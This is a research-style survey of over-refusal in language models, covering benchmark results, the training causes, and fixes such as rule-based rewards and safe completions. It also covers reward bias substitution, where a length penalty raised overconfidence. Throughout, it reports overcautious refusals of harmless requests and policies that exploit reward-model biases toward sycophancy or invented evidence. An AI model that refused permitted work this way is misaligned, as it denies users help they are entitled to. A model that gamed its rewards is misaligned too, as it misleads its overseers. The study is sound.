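Reward models trained only on harmlessness data almost always preferred the refusal, whether or not the request was harmful. Adding helpfulness data corrected much of this, but models trained on both still preferred refusing over helping on more than a third of the harmless prompts. They were also worse than the harmlessness-only models at recognising when to refuse.

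Tanwar and Atanasova examined the models' neurons to find the source of the conflict. About half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model, first from a helpfulness-only model and then from a harmlessness-only one. On safety tasks, the two changes tended to push the mixed model's judgments in opposite directions. The two goals seem to interfere with each other because they use the same parts of the network, and larger models might have more room to keep them separate. The study didn't train a policy, so its results don't show how many refusals such a reward model would produce in a chatbot.

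### Refusals grew with the amount of safety data

Meta measured over-refusal while developing its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes training six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus up to 100,000 safety examples. The six models received 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the safety data. As the share of safety data rose, average safety scores improved greatly and average helpfulness scores stayed the same.

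The averages hid a rise in refusals. While using the models, Meta's researchers noticed that those trained on more safety data answered some questions more conservatively, so they trained a classifier to count refusals of legitimate requests. On ordinary prompts, the refusal rate rose with the amount of safety data but reached only about 0.05% when all of it was used. On 210 prompts written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" (a sweet) recipe, the rate was much higher and also rose with more safety data.

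This result probably shows what happens when a model imitates more safe answers, without a reward model. The training recipe the paper refers to is the one for supervised fine-tuning, applied directly to the pretrained model. However, the paper also says that the researchers varied the data "in the RLHF stage", and people often cite the result as an effect of RLHF.

Meta found that a technique called context distillation also caused refusals. Its researchers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt, collected the model's answers, and then fine-tuned the model to imitate those answers without the instruction. This led to more false refusals when applied to ordinary requests, so they used it only on adversarial prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tracked the rate of false refusals alongside the rate of safety violations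 for the next generation of models. The 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter models to reach similar safety.

Röttger and colleagues introduced XSTest in 2023 and found that Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the test's harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. The model was running with the system prompt that Meta then supplied, and it refused less without that prompt.

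Meta's 0.05% and XSTest's 38% can both be right. If one request in a thousand from ordinary users resembled those in XSTest, refusing 38% to 60% of them would produce an overall rate of about 0.04% to 0.06%. Most users would never notice, but a nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about attacks might run into refusals every day.

### How the tests choose their prompts

XSTest contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts in ten categories. One category uses words with two meanings, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. Others use figures of speech, describe violence in a setting where nobody gets hurt, such as a video game, or ask for a definition or a historical fact. The test also includes harmful prompts with similar wording, so a model can't do well on the whole test just by answering everything.

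Handwritten tests are small, and developers can easily train on them. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) instead uses language models to produce about 80,000 prompts in ten categories. One model writes prompts that sound harmful but are not, and several others check that they are safe. The benchmark also includes some harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything. Most studies use a subset of 1,319 prompts that were difficult for strong models. Refusal rates on this subset are useful for comparing models, but they greatly overstate how often models would refuse users.

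Automatic checking also means that other models partly determine which requests count as harmless, and the line is often unclear. One paper on over-refusal gives "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" as an example of a toxic prompt, though a manager might ask that about dismissing staff.

XSTest and OR-Bench use single prompts. The Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB), from 2025, marks the words in each prompt that are likely to trigger a refusal, so researchers can check whether a model is reacting to those words or to something else. Its multi-turn version, MS-XSB, from the same year, puts requests into longer conversations built around a scenario. A user might explain that they are writing a crime novel and, several messages later, ask how the detective would recognise poisoning. The model must then use the earlier messages to interpret the last one. Needless refusals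 were especially common in the MS-XSB scenarios. Multi-turn tests can also show whether one refusal leads to more, as happened with Anthropic's early assistant.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how a study scores replies. Some studies search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every match as a refusal, even if the reply goes on to help. A reply that avoids those phrases but only lectures the user would count as an answer. Other studies have an AI judge read the whole reply, so results from different papers are not directly comparable.

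### Training on one prompt changes the answers to its neighbours

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied how refusal spreads during supervised fine-tuning. They trained three base models, two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3 8B, on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals, without any preference comparisons. After training, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but all three refused between 21% and 34% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together during training.

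To explain this, Lu and colleagues looked at gradients. A gradient lists how much each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a particular response more likely. When a model trains on a harmful prompt, each parameter moves a small step along that prompt's gradient. The same step also changes the response to every other prompt. In simplified form,

change in log p(refusal | harmless prompt) ≈ η · (g_harmless · g_harmful)

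where η is the size of the step and each g is the gradient that makes a refusal more likely for that prompt. The dot between them is the inner product, which is large when two gradients point the same way. If they have equal length and are 30 degrees apart, the harmless prompt gets 87% of the push towards refusal that the harmful one gets. At 90 degrees it gets none.

Lu and colleagues compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless ones that sounded harmful and 25 ordinary instructions. The first two groups were very similar before safety training and remained so throughout, so training a model to refuse the harmful prompts also affected how it responded to the harmless ones that resembled them. Even for an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms, the smallest model's probability of refusing reached about 10% during training, although its answers still looked normal.

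The comparison used few prompts and only the first token of each reply, partly because computing the full similarity takes too much memory. But when the researchers made the two groups less similar in an extra training stage before safety training, needless refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence for the explanation than the correlation alone.

The first token matters because many refusals open with the same words. In *Refuse without Refusal*, another supervised fine-tuning experiment, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") from the explanation that usually follows it. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the refusals. When the training refusals opened with the stock sentence, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The figure rose to 60% when the sentence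 came at the end and to 71% when it was left out.

The version without the stock sentence complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one test, the same as before, but compliance rose from 2% to 6% in another. Explanations that named the actual problem also helped. Models trained on explanations such as "counterfeiting money is illegal" answered 80% of the harmless prompts, compared with 66% for models trained on vague explanations about "this kind of behavior". A stock refusal fits any prompt, so the model gets little practice in identifying what was wrong with a particular one.

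### Harmless words in harmful requests

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. "Can you help me", "create a video" and "endorse my product" are harmless phrases, but training a model to refuse this request also teaches it to associate each of them with refusal. The researchers call such phrases refusal triggers.

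They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally and securely. They then rewrote the results three more times, moving further from the original each time. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 refused these harmless requests before and after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning gave helpful answers four times the weight of refusals.

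| Harmless request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, other wording kept | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Same content in different words | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One detail may be missing | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Any details may be missing | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Paraphrasing barely changed the refusal rate, so the model was responding to more than exact phrases. Refusals fell only when the content moved away from the harmful original. The researchers then trained another model only on refusals and tested it on everyday requests. In that model's internal representations, the requests it refused were also closer to the triggers than the requests it answered.

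The triggers can't explain every refusal. In the paper's main comparison, a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on refusals and ordinary instructions refused 96% of school maths problems, which have little in common with requests about stolen documents. Some of the 71% in the table may therefore reflect a general tendency to refuse. The fall to 45% as the content changes is better evidence that resemblance matters.

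Xue and colleagues also paired the harmless rewrites with helpful answers during training. This reduced needless refusals considerably, but not "to below the baseline level". On OR-Bench's hard prompts, the refusal rate was 17% before any safety training and 59% with their method.

### Why correct labels don't prevent the error

An obvious remedy is to include requests like the one about the Python process in the training data with helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues tried this on three chat models in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026). Their 500 correctly labelled training examples were 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with answers, and 100 harmless requests that sounded harmful, also with answers. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 66% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, up from 26%, but still refused about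 a third. Gemma 7B answered 58%, down from 62%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining refusals to an imbalance between harmful and harmless examples. Refusals are much alike, so the gradients from harmful examples point in similar directions and add up. Helpful answers to different questions have little in common, so their gradients point in many directions. Suppose each of 200 harmful examples pushes the Python question one unit towards refusal, and one example of a helpful answer to that question pushes it back by 50 units. The net push is 150 units towards refusal, even though all 201 examples are labelled correctly. A similar question that isn't in the training data may get almost no push away from refusal.

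The paper expresses this with a margin, the log-probability of refusing a harmless prompt minus the log-probability of helping. A step of size η along the harmful examples' training direction changes the margin by about

η · (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harmful

Here g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for refusing and for helping on the harmless prompt, and g_harmful is the average gradient from the harmful examples. The margin moves towards refusal whenever g_harmful resembles g_refuse more than it resembles g_help.

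To see how often this happens, the researchers tested three models on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts that were not in the training data. They did this after each of five passes through the training data and repeated the analysis with five random seeds. Ten directions contained between 82% and 89% of the strength of the average harmful gradient. For 70% to 84% of the harmless prompts, the models met a condition which guarantees that a small enough training step pushes them towards refusal. This condition held about as often late in training as early on.

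The formula predicted individual prompts less well. When Chen and colleagues applied an actual step and measured how much each margin moved, the correlation with the prediction was only 0.24 to 0.37. The analysis also covers only the push from harmful examples, so it doesn't show that this push outweighs everything else in a full training run. The researchers say this push need not be the only cause of over-refusal.

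They also plotted the models' internal representations of the prompts. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. The model may represent the difference at first but lose it before producing a response. But a two-dimensional plot of data with thousands of dimensions can make groups appear to overlap when they don't, and Lu and colleagues found that classifiers using internal features could not reliably separate the two kinds of prompt.

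### What changes under reinforcement learning

The experiments on gradients and stock phrases all used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show that preference optimisation spreads refusals in the same way. In a rare comparison, Xue and colleagues trained the same version of Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests using either supervised fine-tuning or PPO. For PPO, a fixed rule checked whether each response was harmful, so no preference data affected the reward. The table shows how often each version refused harmless prompts.

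| Harmless prompts | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Harmless requests from JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 67.0% |
| General chat | 5.0% | 57.2% | 6.7% |
| School maths | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 2.1% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused more than half of the general chat requests and over 95% of the prompts in each of the other sets. After PPO, it still refused nearly all of OR-Bench's hard prompts, but it answered maths problems and ordinary questions about as readily as before. The KL penalty may be the reason, because it discourages changes that earn no reward, and refusing a maths problem earns none. The two methods didn't reach quite the same level of safety, and the supervised run was unusually destructive, so the gap in refusal rates may differ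 in other models. But over-refusal clearly doesn't require biased raters, since a rule that penalises harmful responses and gives no credit for helping can also produce it.

The stages can also reinforce each other. Suppose a reward model scores a refusal of some harmless prompt one point above a helpful answer, and β is 0.25. In the exact solution for RLHF, preference optimisation multiplies the odds of refusing by e⁴, or about 55. A model that refuses the prompt 0.1% of the time after supervised fine-tuning would then refuse it about 5% of the time, while one that starts at 5% would reach 74%.

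## How often do current models refuse needlessly, and what reduces it?

Refusing is the safe default under a reward that penalises harm and gives no credit for helping, such as Xue and colleagues' rule. A developer can change the reward to penalise needless refusals or to give credit for whatever help the model can safely provide, and OpenAI has tried both.

### Rules that penalise needless refusals

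*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI accidentally trained a model to refuse harmless requests. Annotators who knew the company's safety policy rated four answers to each of several thousand harmful and harmless prompts. After PPO with a reward model trained on these ratings, the language model had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the researchers' test.

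The cause was an imbalance in the preference data. The instructions called for varied answers but didn't specify how many should be refusals, so only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that annotators had marked down. As a result, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. The reward model gave needless refusals nearly the same score as helpful answers, so the policy's reward barely fell if it refused every request. These ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

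OpenAI then replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal and trained a new model, which no longer refused everything. This is more direct evidence that preference data can cause over-refusal than Anthropic's account of its early assistant, because OpenAI changed the data and saw the behaviour change.

Even the repaired model refused many harmless requests, so Mu and colleagues added a second score to the reward:

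total reward = preference score + Σ wᵢ φᵢ

Each φ is a feature of the answer, such as the probability that it refuses, apologises or criticises the user. Another language model estimates these probabilities. Rules specify which features are desirable for each kind of request. A harmful request should get a brief refusal without a lecture, a message about self-harm should get a sympathetic refusal, and a harmless request should get a full answer. The researchers generated good and bad answers to the same prompts and fitted the weights w so that the better answer would score at least one point higher.

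Suppose the preference score for the question about the Python process is 2.1 for a helpful answer and 2.0 for a polite refusal. With β = 0.5, the exact solution for RLHF multiplies the odds of helping by e^0.2, or only about 1.2. If the rules subtract 2 points for refusing a harmless request, the gap grows to 2.1 points and the solution multiplies the odds by about 67 instead.

The table shows how members of the research team judged three models' answers to 283 harmless and 70 harmful prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

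| Training | Harmless requests refused | Answers with unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Helpfulness data and repaired safety ratings | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Training with rule-based rewards removed most of the needless refusals, but the resulting model gave some unsafe answers that the model trained on human ratings avoided. The method also needs a capable grader. The smallest grader was right about an answer's features only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest, and needless refusals were less common with larger graders.

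The rules also depend on sorting the requests correctly. An automatic system decided which training prompts the model should answer, and human labellers agreed with it on 85% of them. When a request could be innocent or malicious, there may be no correct label.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of this problem from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering problem, but replied only that it couldn't help when the prompt was worded more bluntly.

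For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method called safe completions, which scores the answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 if the answer follows the company's policy, 0 if it seriously violates the policy, and in between for minor violations. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by clearly explaining the reason for a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

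OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity, which had required models to refuse anything that closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Models should now consider whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so a question about how thieves steal cars may get a broad overview of well-known methods. They should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

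With some invented scores, the reward for four answers to the question about car thieves might look like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Broad overview of common methods | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A flat refusal scores no higher than the dangerous instructions, so it is no longer a safe default. The overview scores 0.7 whether a thief or a worried car owner is asking, so the model has less need to infer the person's intent.

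One weakness of the formula is that the reward never falls below zero, so a model that commits a serious violation loses only the reward it would have earned with another answer. If the model were unsure how the grader would judge the instructions, it would earn the most on average by giving them whenever their chance of passing was above 70%. A developer who wanted more caution would have to make the reward negative for serious violations.

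Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other respects. The 2,000 prompts were about illicit behaviour and came from real ChatGPT use. Three to five people judged each pair of answers. The last column leaves out ties.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
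|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

People found answers from models trained with safe completions more helpful and at least as safe. These models' unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous. On biological topics, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

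These results are less informative about harmless requests. In a larger test with an AI grader, safe completions raised the test model's helpfulness by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. A flat refusal scored 1 on that scale and safety advice that didn't help with the task scored 2, so much of the gain came from better refusals. For harmless prompts, Yuan and colleagues report helpfulness scores but not refusal rates.

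Some users may get less help from GPT-5 than from o3. GPT-5 refused to give figures for the fireworks question that o3 had answered, and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data instead. That may be the right policy, but a licensed professional with a legitimate question would have found o3 more useful.

### Two methods from 2026

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that a reasoning model's safety reasoning often just confirms a decision it would have made anyway. Their method separately rewards the model for exploring risky interpretations of a request while it reasons and for giving a safe final answer. They hope that a model which has considered several interpretations will be better at telling an ambiguous request from a harmful one.

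A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer harmless prompts. The same starting model scored 0.892 when training on harmful prompts rewarded only the safety of its final answer, and a 7-billion-parameter model from earlier work scored 0.909.

The measure is the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so it doesn't show which rate improved. It also slightly favours uneven results. A model that resists every attack and answers 80% of harmless prompts scores 0.906, while one that manages 90% on both scores 0.900.

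Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, take the opposite view of reasoning and require it to be free of harmful content as well. Their safety rewards alone made a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek R1 refuse almost half of the harmless prompts in three tests. They then added harmless training prompts that looked harmful, with rewards for three things:

- The reasoning recognises that the prompt is harmless.
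- The answer is consistent with that reasoning and doesn't refuse.
- The answer is correct and helpful.

GPT-4o assigns the reward scores, with written guidance for most of them. Although Sun and colleagues call them verifiable, these rewards are closer to an AI judge's opinion than to the result of a unit test.

The table gives refusal rates on XSTest and two similar sets of harmless prompts. The last column is the average share of safe responses on two tests with harmful prompts.

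| Training | XSTest | OKTest | FalseReject | Average refusals | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| Safety rewards only | 42% | 36% | 65% | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| Safety rewards and rewards for harmless prompts | 10% | 18% | 39% | 22.3% | 96.0% |

The extra rewards more than halved needless refusals and reduced safety by about 3 percentage points. But the model still refused nearly five times as many harmless prompts as it had before any safety training. Its harmless training prompts came from the FalseReject collection, yet it still refused most often on FalseReject prompts, so training on similar examples fell well short of solving the problem. A model trained with SafeChain, an earlier method in the same comparison, refused only 2% of harmless prompts, but just 59% of its responses to harmful prompts were safe.

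### Refusal rates in system cards

Commercial models refuse far fewer harmless requests in their developers' own tests. Developers publish many of these results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) covers harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It gives one refusal rate for the model alone and another for the model with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai.

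| Model | Refused, no system prompt | Refused, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |

All four models refused more often with the claude.ai prompt, which contains extra safety instructions. Sonnet 5's rate rose by almost a percentage point, and its training can't explain the difference because the model was the same. The prompt also raised Sonnet 5's share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 96.7% to 99.2%.

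Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. A year earlier, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reported a rate of 0.08%, compared with 0.05% for Opus 4. The margins of error were larger than the difference, so these figures don't show which of the two refused less.

Sonnet 5's refusal rate of 0.59% is about seven times Opus 4.1's 0.08%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2025 test was in English only and Anthropic has changed the prompts since then. Anthropic warns in its system cards that even the same model's results can differ between cards for this reason.

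A model's refusal rate can depend more on the choice of prompts than on the choice of model. In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, the model trained on human safety ratings refused 4.5% of the XSTest prompts and 15.6% of OpenAI's own harmless prompts, as judged by the same automatic measure. Refusal rates are therefore comparable only when the prompts, the test conditions and the method of identifying refusals are the same.

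### What a low average can hide

Sonnet 5's overall refusal rate was 0.59%. The increase since Sonnet 4.6 was concentrated in questions about explosives, where Sonnet 5 was sometimes too cautious about subjects such as safety procedures and regulation. The refusals were not all in one area, but if they had been, and Anthropic's 16 policy areas had equal numbers of prompts, the rate in that area would have been 9.4%.

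The rate of needless refusal differs more from the average in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones in Claude Code, its programming tool, and ran each request ten times. The permitted requests included testing websites for vulnerabilities and analysing the results of security tests.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests refused |
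|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 0.4% |

Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused about three times as many permitted ones. With only 61 permitted requests, refusing the same five every time would produce a rate of about 8%, so a few unusual prompts may account for much of the increase.

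Mythos Preview refused 0.01% of harmless requests in the general test but 10.8% of permitted requests in this one. Mythos 5 was almost as strict as Sonnet 5 with malicious requests but refused hardly any permitted ones, so a model can evidently be strict without refusing legitimate requests.

Some excessive caution doesn't show up in refusal rates. One test of social bias gives a passage about two people and asks, for instance, which of them was forgetful. When the passage contained the answer, Sonnet 5 was right 72.4% of the time, down from 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Almost all of the drop came from questions where it said "cannot be determined", which a refusal test would probably count as an answer.

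None of these figures shows which stage of training produced the refusals.

### When something outside the model blocks the request

A chatbot may also fail to help because a separate classifier stops the exchange. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for cybersecurity activity in conversations with its models. For Sonnet 5, they block attempts to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) by default, but don't normally block searches for vulnerabilities. Defenders also write exploits to find weaknesses in their own systems, and security professionals can apply for an exemption.

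These blocks reduced Sonnet 5's success rate from 52.7% to zero on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Anthropic measured Sonnet 5's refusal rates without the production safeguards, so those figures don't include requests that the classifiers would have blocked.

Users' complaints about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 concerned classifiers, so they aren't evidence about preference optimisation. The model itself refused only 0.01% of harmless requests in Anthropic's general test without a system prompt.

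Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5's let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Users may therefore get help from Opus 5 with searches that Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked, even if the two models themselves are equally likely to answer. Better preference data could not have removed that block, because the classifier in Fable 5's safeguards would still have stopped the request.

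## Does correcting one side effect make another worse?

Most corrections for side effects target one habit at a time. A developer may penalise length because answers are too long, then add another correction when a later test finds flattery. But the habits are connected. A hedge such as "I think" adds words, so a penalty on length also slightly penalises hedging. Lamparth and colleagues call the resulting failure "reward bias substitution". A correction stops the policy from exploiting one flaw in the reward, and training then pushes it harder towards another.

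### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward was the score r from the Skywork reward model based on Llama 8B, minus λ points for every 100 tokens:

reward = r − λ · (tokens / 100)

They trained four copies at each of three settings, λ = 0, 4 and 8. They then asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 TriviaQA questions, for which it also had to give the probability that its answer was right. The table gives the averages, with expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

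| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| ECE of stated confidence | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The strongest penalty made answers 34 tokens shorter than they were after training without one. It also lowered the models' accuracy on TriviaQA by 15 points, while their stated confidence rose. MMLU accuracy didn't change, so the models hadn't become less capable generally. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be sure of with four runs.

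The penalty was the only planned difference between the runs, so it very probably caused the harm. How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation pressure shifted from length to confidence, because reward models already score hedged answers lower and the penalty lowered those scores further. But the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and only 4 points of that increase came from higher confidence. The other 15 came from lower accuracy, which a more confident tone doesn't explain.

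The researchers didn't count how often the models declined to answer, which the test would have marked as wrong. They think this is unlikely to matter, and a model that declined more often would probably not have shown the rise in confidence. Accuracy also varied a good deal across the four runs at λ = 8, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers one small model and one reward model.

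Preference optimisation without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so in this experiment adding the penalty caused the overconfidence. A developer who compared only the starting model with the final, length-corrected one could easily have blamed RLHF instead.

This doesn't rule out preference optimisation as a cause of overconfidence in general. The training was short and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. It also started from Meta's chat model, which had already been through post-training and was about 25 points overconfident. The experiment can't show which stage of Meta's training caused that overconfidence.

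### How removing one reward strengthens another habit

An illustration with invented numbers shows how pressure can move between traits. Suppose the reward depends on an answer's length and its confidence, both measured in standard deviations, so that each has a variance of 1. Among the starting model's answers the two have a correlation of −0.5, because long answers tend to contain more hedging. Each unit of either trait earns one point, and β = 1. If the traits follow bell curves, the exact solution for RLHF changes the average of each trait by

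(its own reward × its variance + the other trait's reward × their covariance) / β

With both rewards in place, length and confidence each rise by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the developer removes the reward for length, length changes by 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and confidence by 1 + 0 = 1. Answers end up shorter than they were before training, which looks like a success, but confidence rises twice as much as it did without the correction.

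The reward for confidence is the same before and after the correction. Longer answers tended to be hedged, so rewarding length had kept confidence lower. Removing that reward let confidence rise, and penalising length would raise it further. With a penalty of one point per unit of length, length would fall by 1.5 and confidence would rise by 1.5.

The result depends on the sign of the correlation. If long answers tended to be more confident, with a correlation of +0.5, both traits would rise by 1.5 under the original reward. Removing the reward for length would then make both traits rise less, with confidence rising by only 1. With no correlation, removing that reward wouldn't affect confidence.

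Some evidence suggests that length and confidence are negatively correlated in real models. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which models wrote longer answers when they were uncertain. Lamparth and colleagues' own analysis of sycophancy used 14,375 replies from eight models to people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these people to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for differences between models and posts.

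That would suggest that penalising length makes models more sycophantic. But in the training experiment, the rate at which models abandoned correct answers under user pressure didn't change significantly. By contrast, in another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a policy that learned to exploit a reward model's bias towards long answers also became more sycophantic. Sycophancy means something different in each of these tests. The associations may also differ between models, so a developer can't assume that a correlation found in one model's answers will hold in another's.

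A length penalty could also increase rewarded features other than confidence and sycophancy. A 2026 audit of the same Skywork reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found ten features that the model rewarded but a strong AI judge disliked. One was an invented quotation from a named official. In principle, a length penalty could therefore push a policy towards persuasive hallucination, but the experiment with the penalty didn't test for invented evidence.

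### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, testing whether it still ranks good answers above bad ones and whether its scores still rise with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere.

The proof uses one reward model, one correction, one test set and four starting models. The test answers are fixed, so every score calculated from them is the same whichever starting model the developer trains. But length correlates differently with other traits in each starting model's own answers, and those correlations determine what training does.

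The table works this through for β = 1. Length, confidence and quality each earn one point per unit, and the correction removes the reward for length. The changes are relative to training with the uncorrected reward. (The correlation with confidence is positive in the original proof. It is negative here to match the example above, and the argument is the same.)

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
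|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias moved, worse answers |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help, because the trained policy will write different answers. A larger test set with extra sections on sycophancy or formatting wouldn't help either, because its scores would also be the same in all four cases.

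A correction usually changes the spread of the scores, which affects the policy like a change in β. Ranking accuracy does not detect this change either.

The theorem shows that the four outcomes can look identical but does not show that they are equally common. Fixed tests still provide some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy correlated at 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. In another comparison they cite, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest of four policies, though the policies differed by little more than a point.

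To find out what a correction did, a developer has to optimise one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then compare their answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with best-of-N or a short reinforcement-learning run, using at least two starting models from different families. The comparison should cover true quality, the spread of the reward scores, and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They prove that the changes in quality and in the other unwanted traits are together enough to tell the four outcomes apart.

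This can rule out a shift only among the traits the developer measures. It also needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's flaws, which is hard to find for the open-ended tasks where developers rely on preferences. Any change in another unwanted trait counts as substitution under the definition, even a welcome one such as a fall in false certainty, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

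Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections against this standard, and none met it. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting, two of them in the researchers' own re-tests. Another twelve had reported improvements in the trained policy's answers but inadequate tracking of the other traits. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy's answers improved. No work in the survey measured the trained policy's confidence, even though a length correction could easily remove hedges. Some of these corrections may have worked well, but their published results don't rule out a new problem elsewhere.

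### Removing a bias direction inside the reward model

A correction can act on the reward model's internal representation of an answer. Just before it gives a score, the model has turned the question and answer into a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues recorded these numbers for padded and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems, then subtracted the average of the concise ones from the average of the padded ones. The result is a direction, p, along which the model's representation changes as an answer gets wordier. With p scaled to have length 1, the edit is

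h′ = h − (p · h) p

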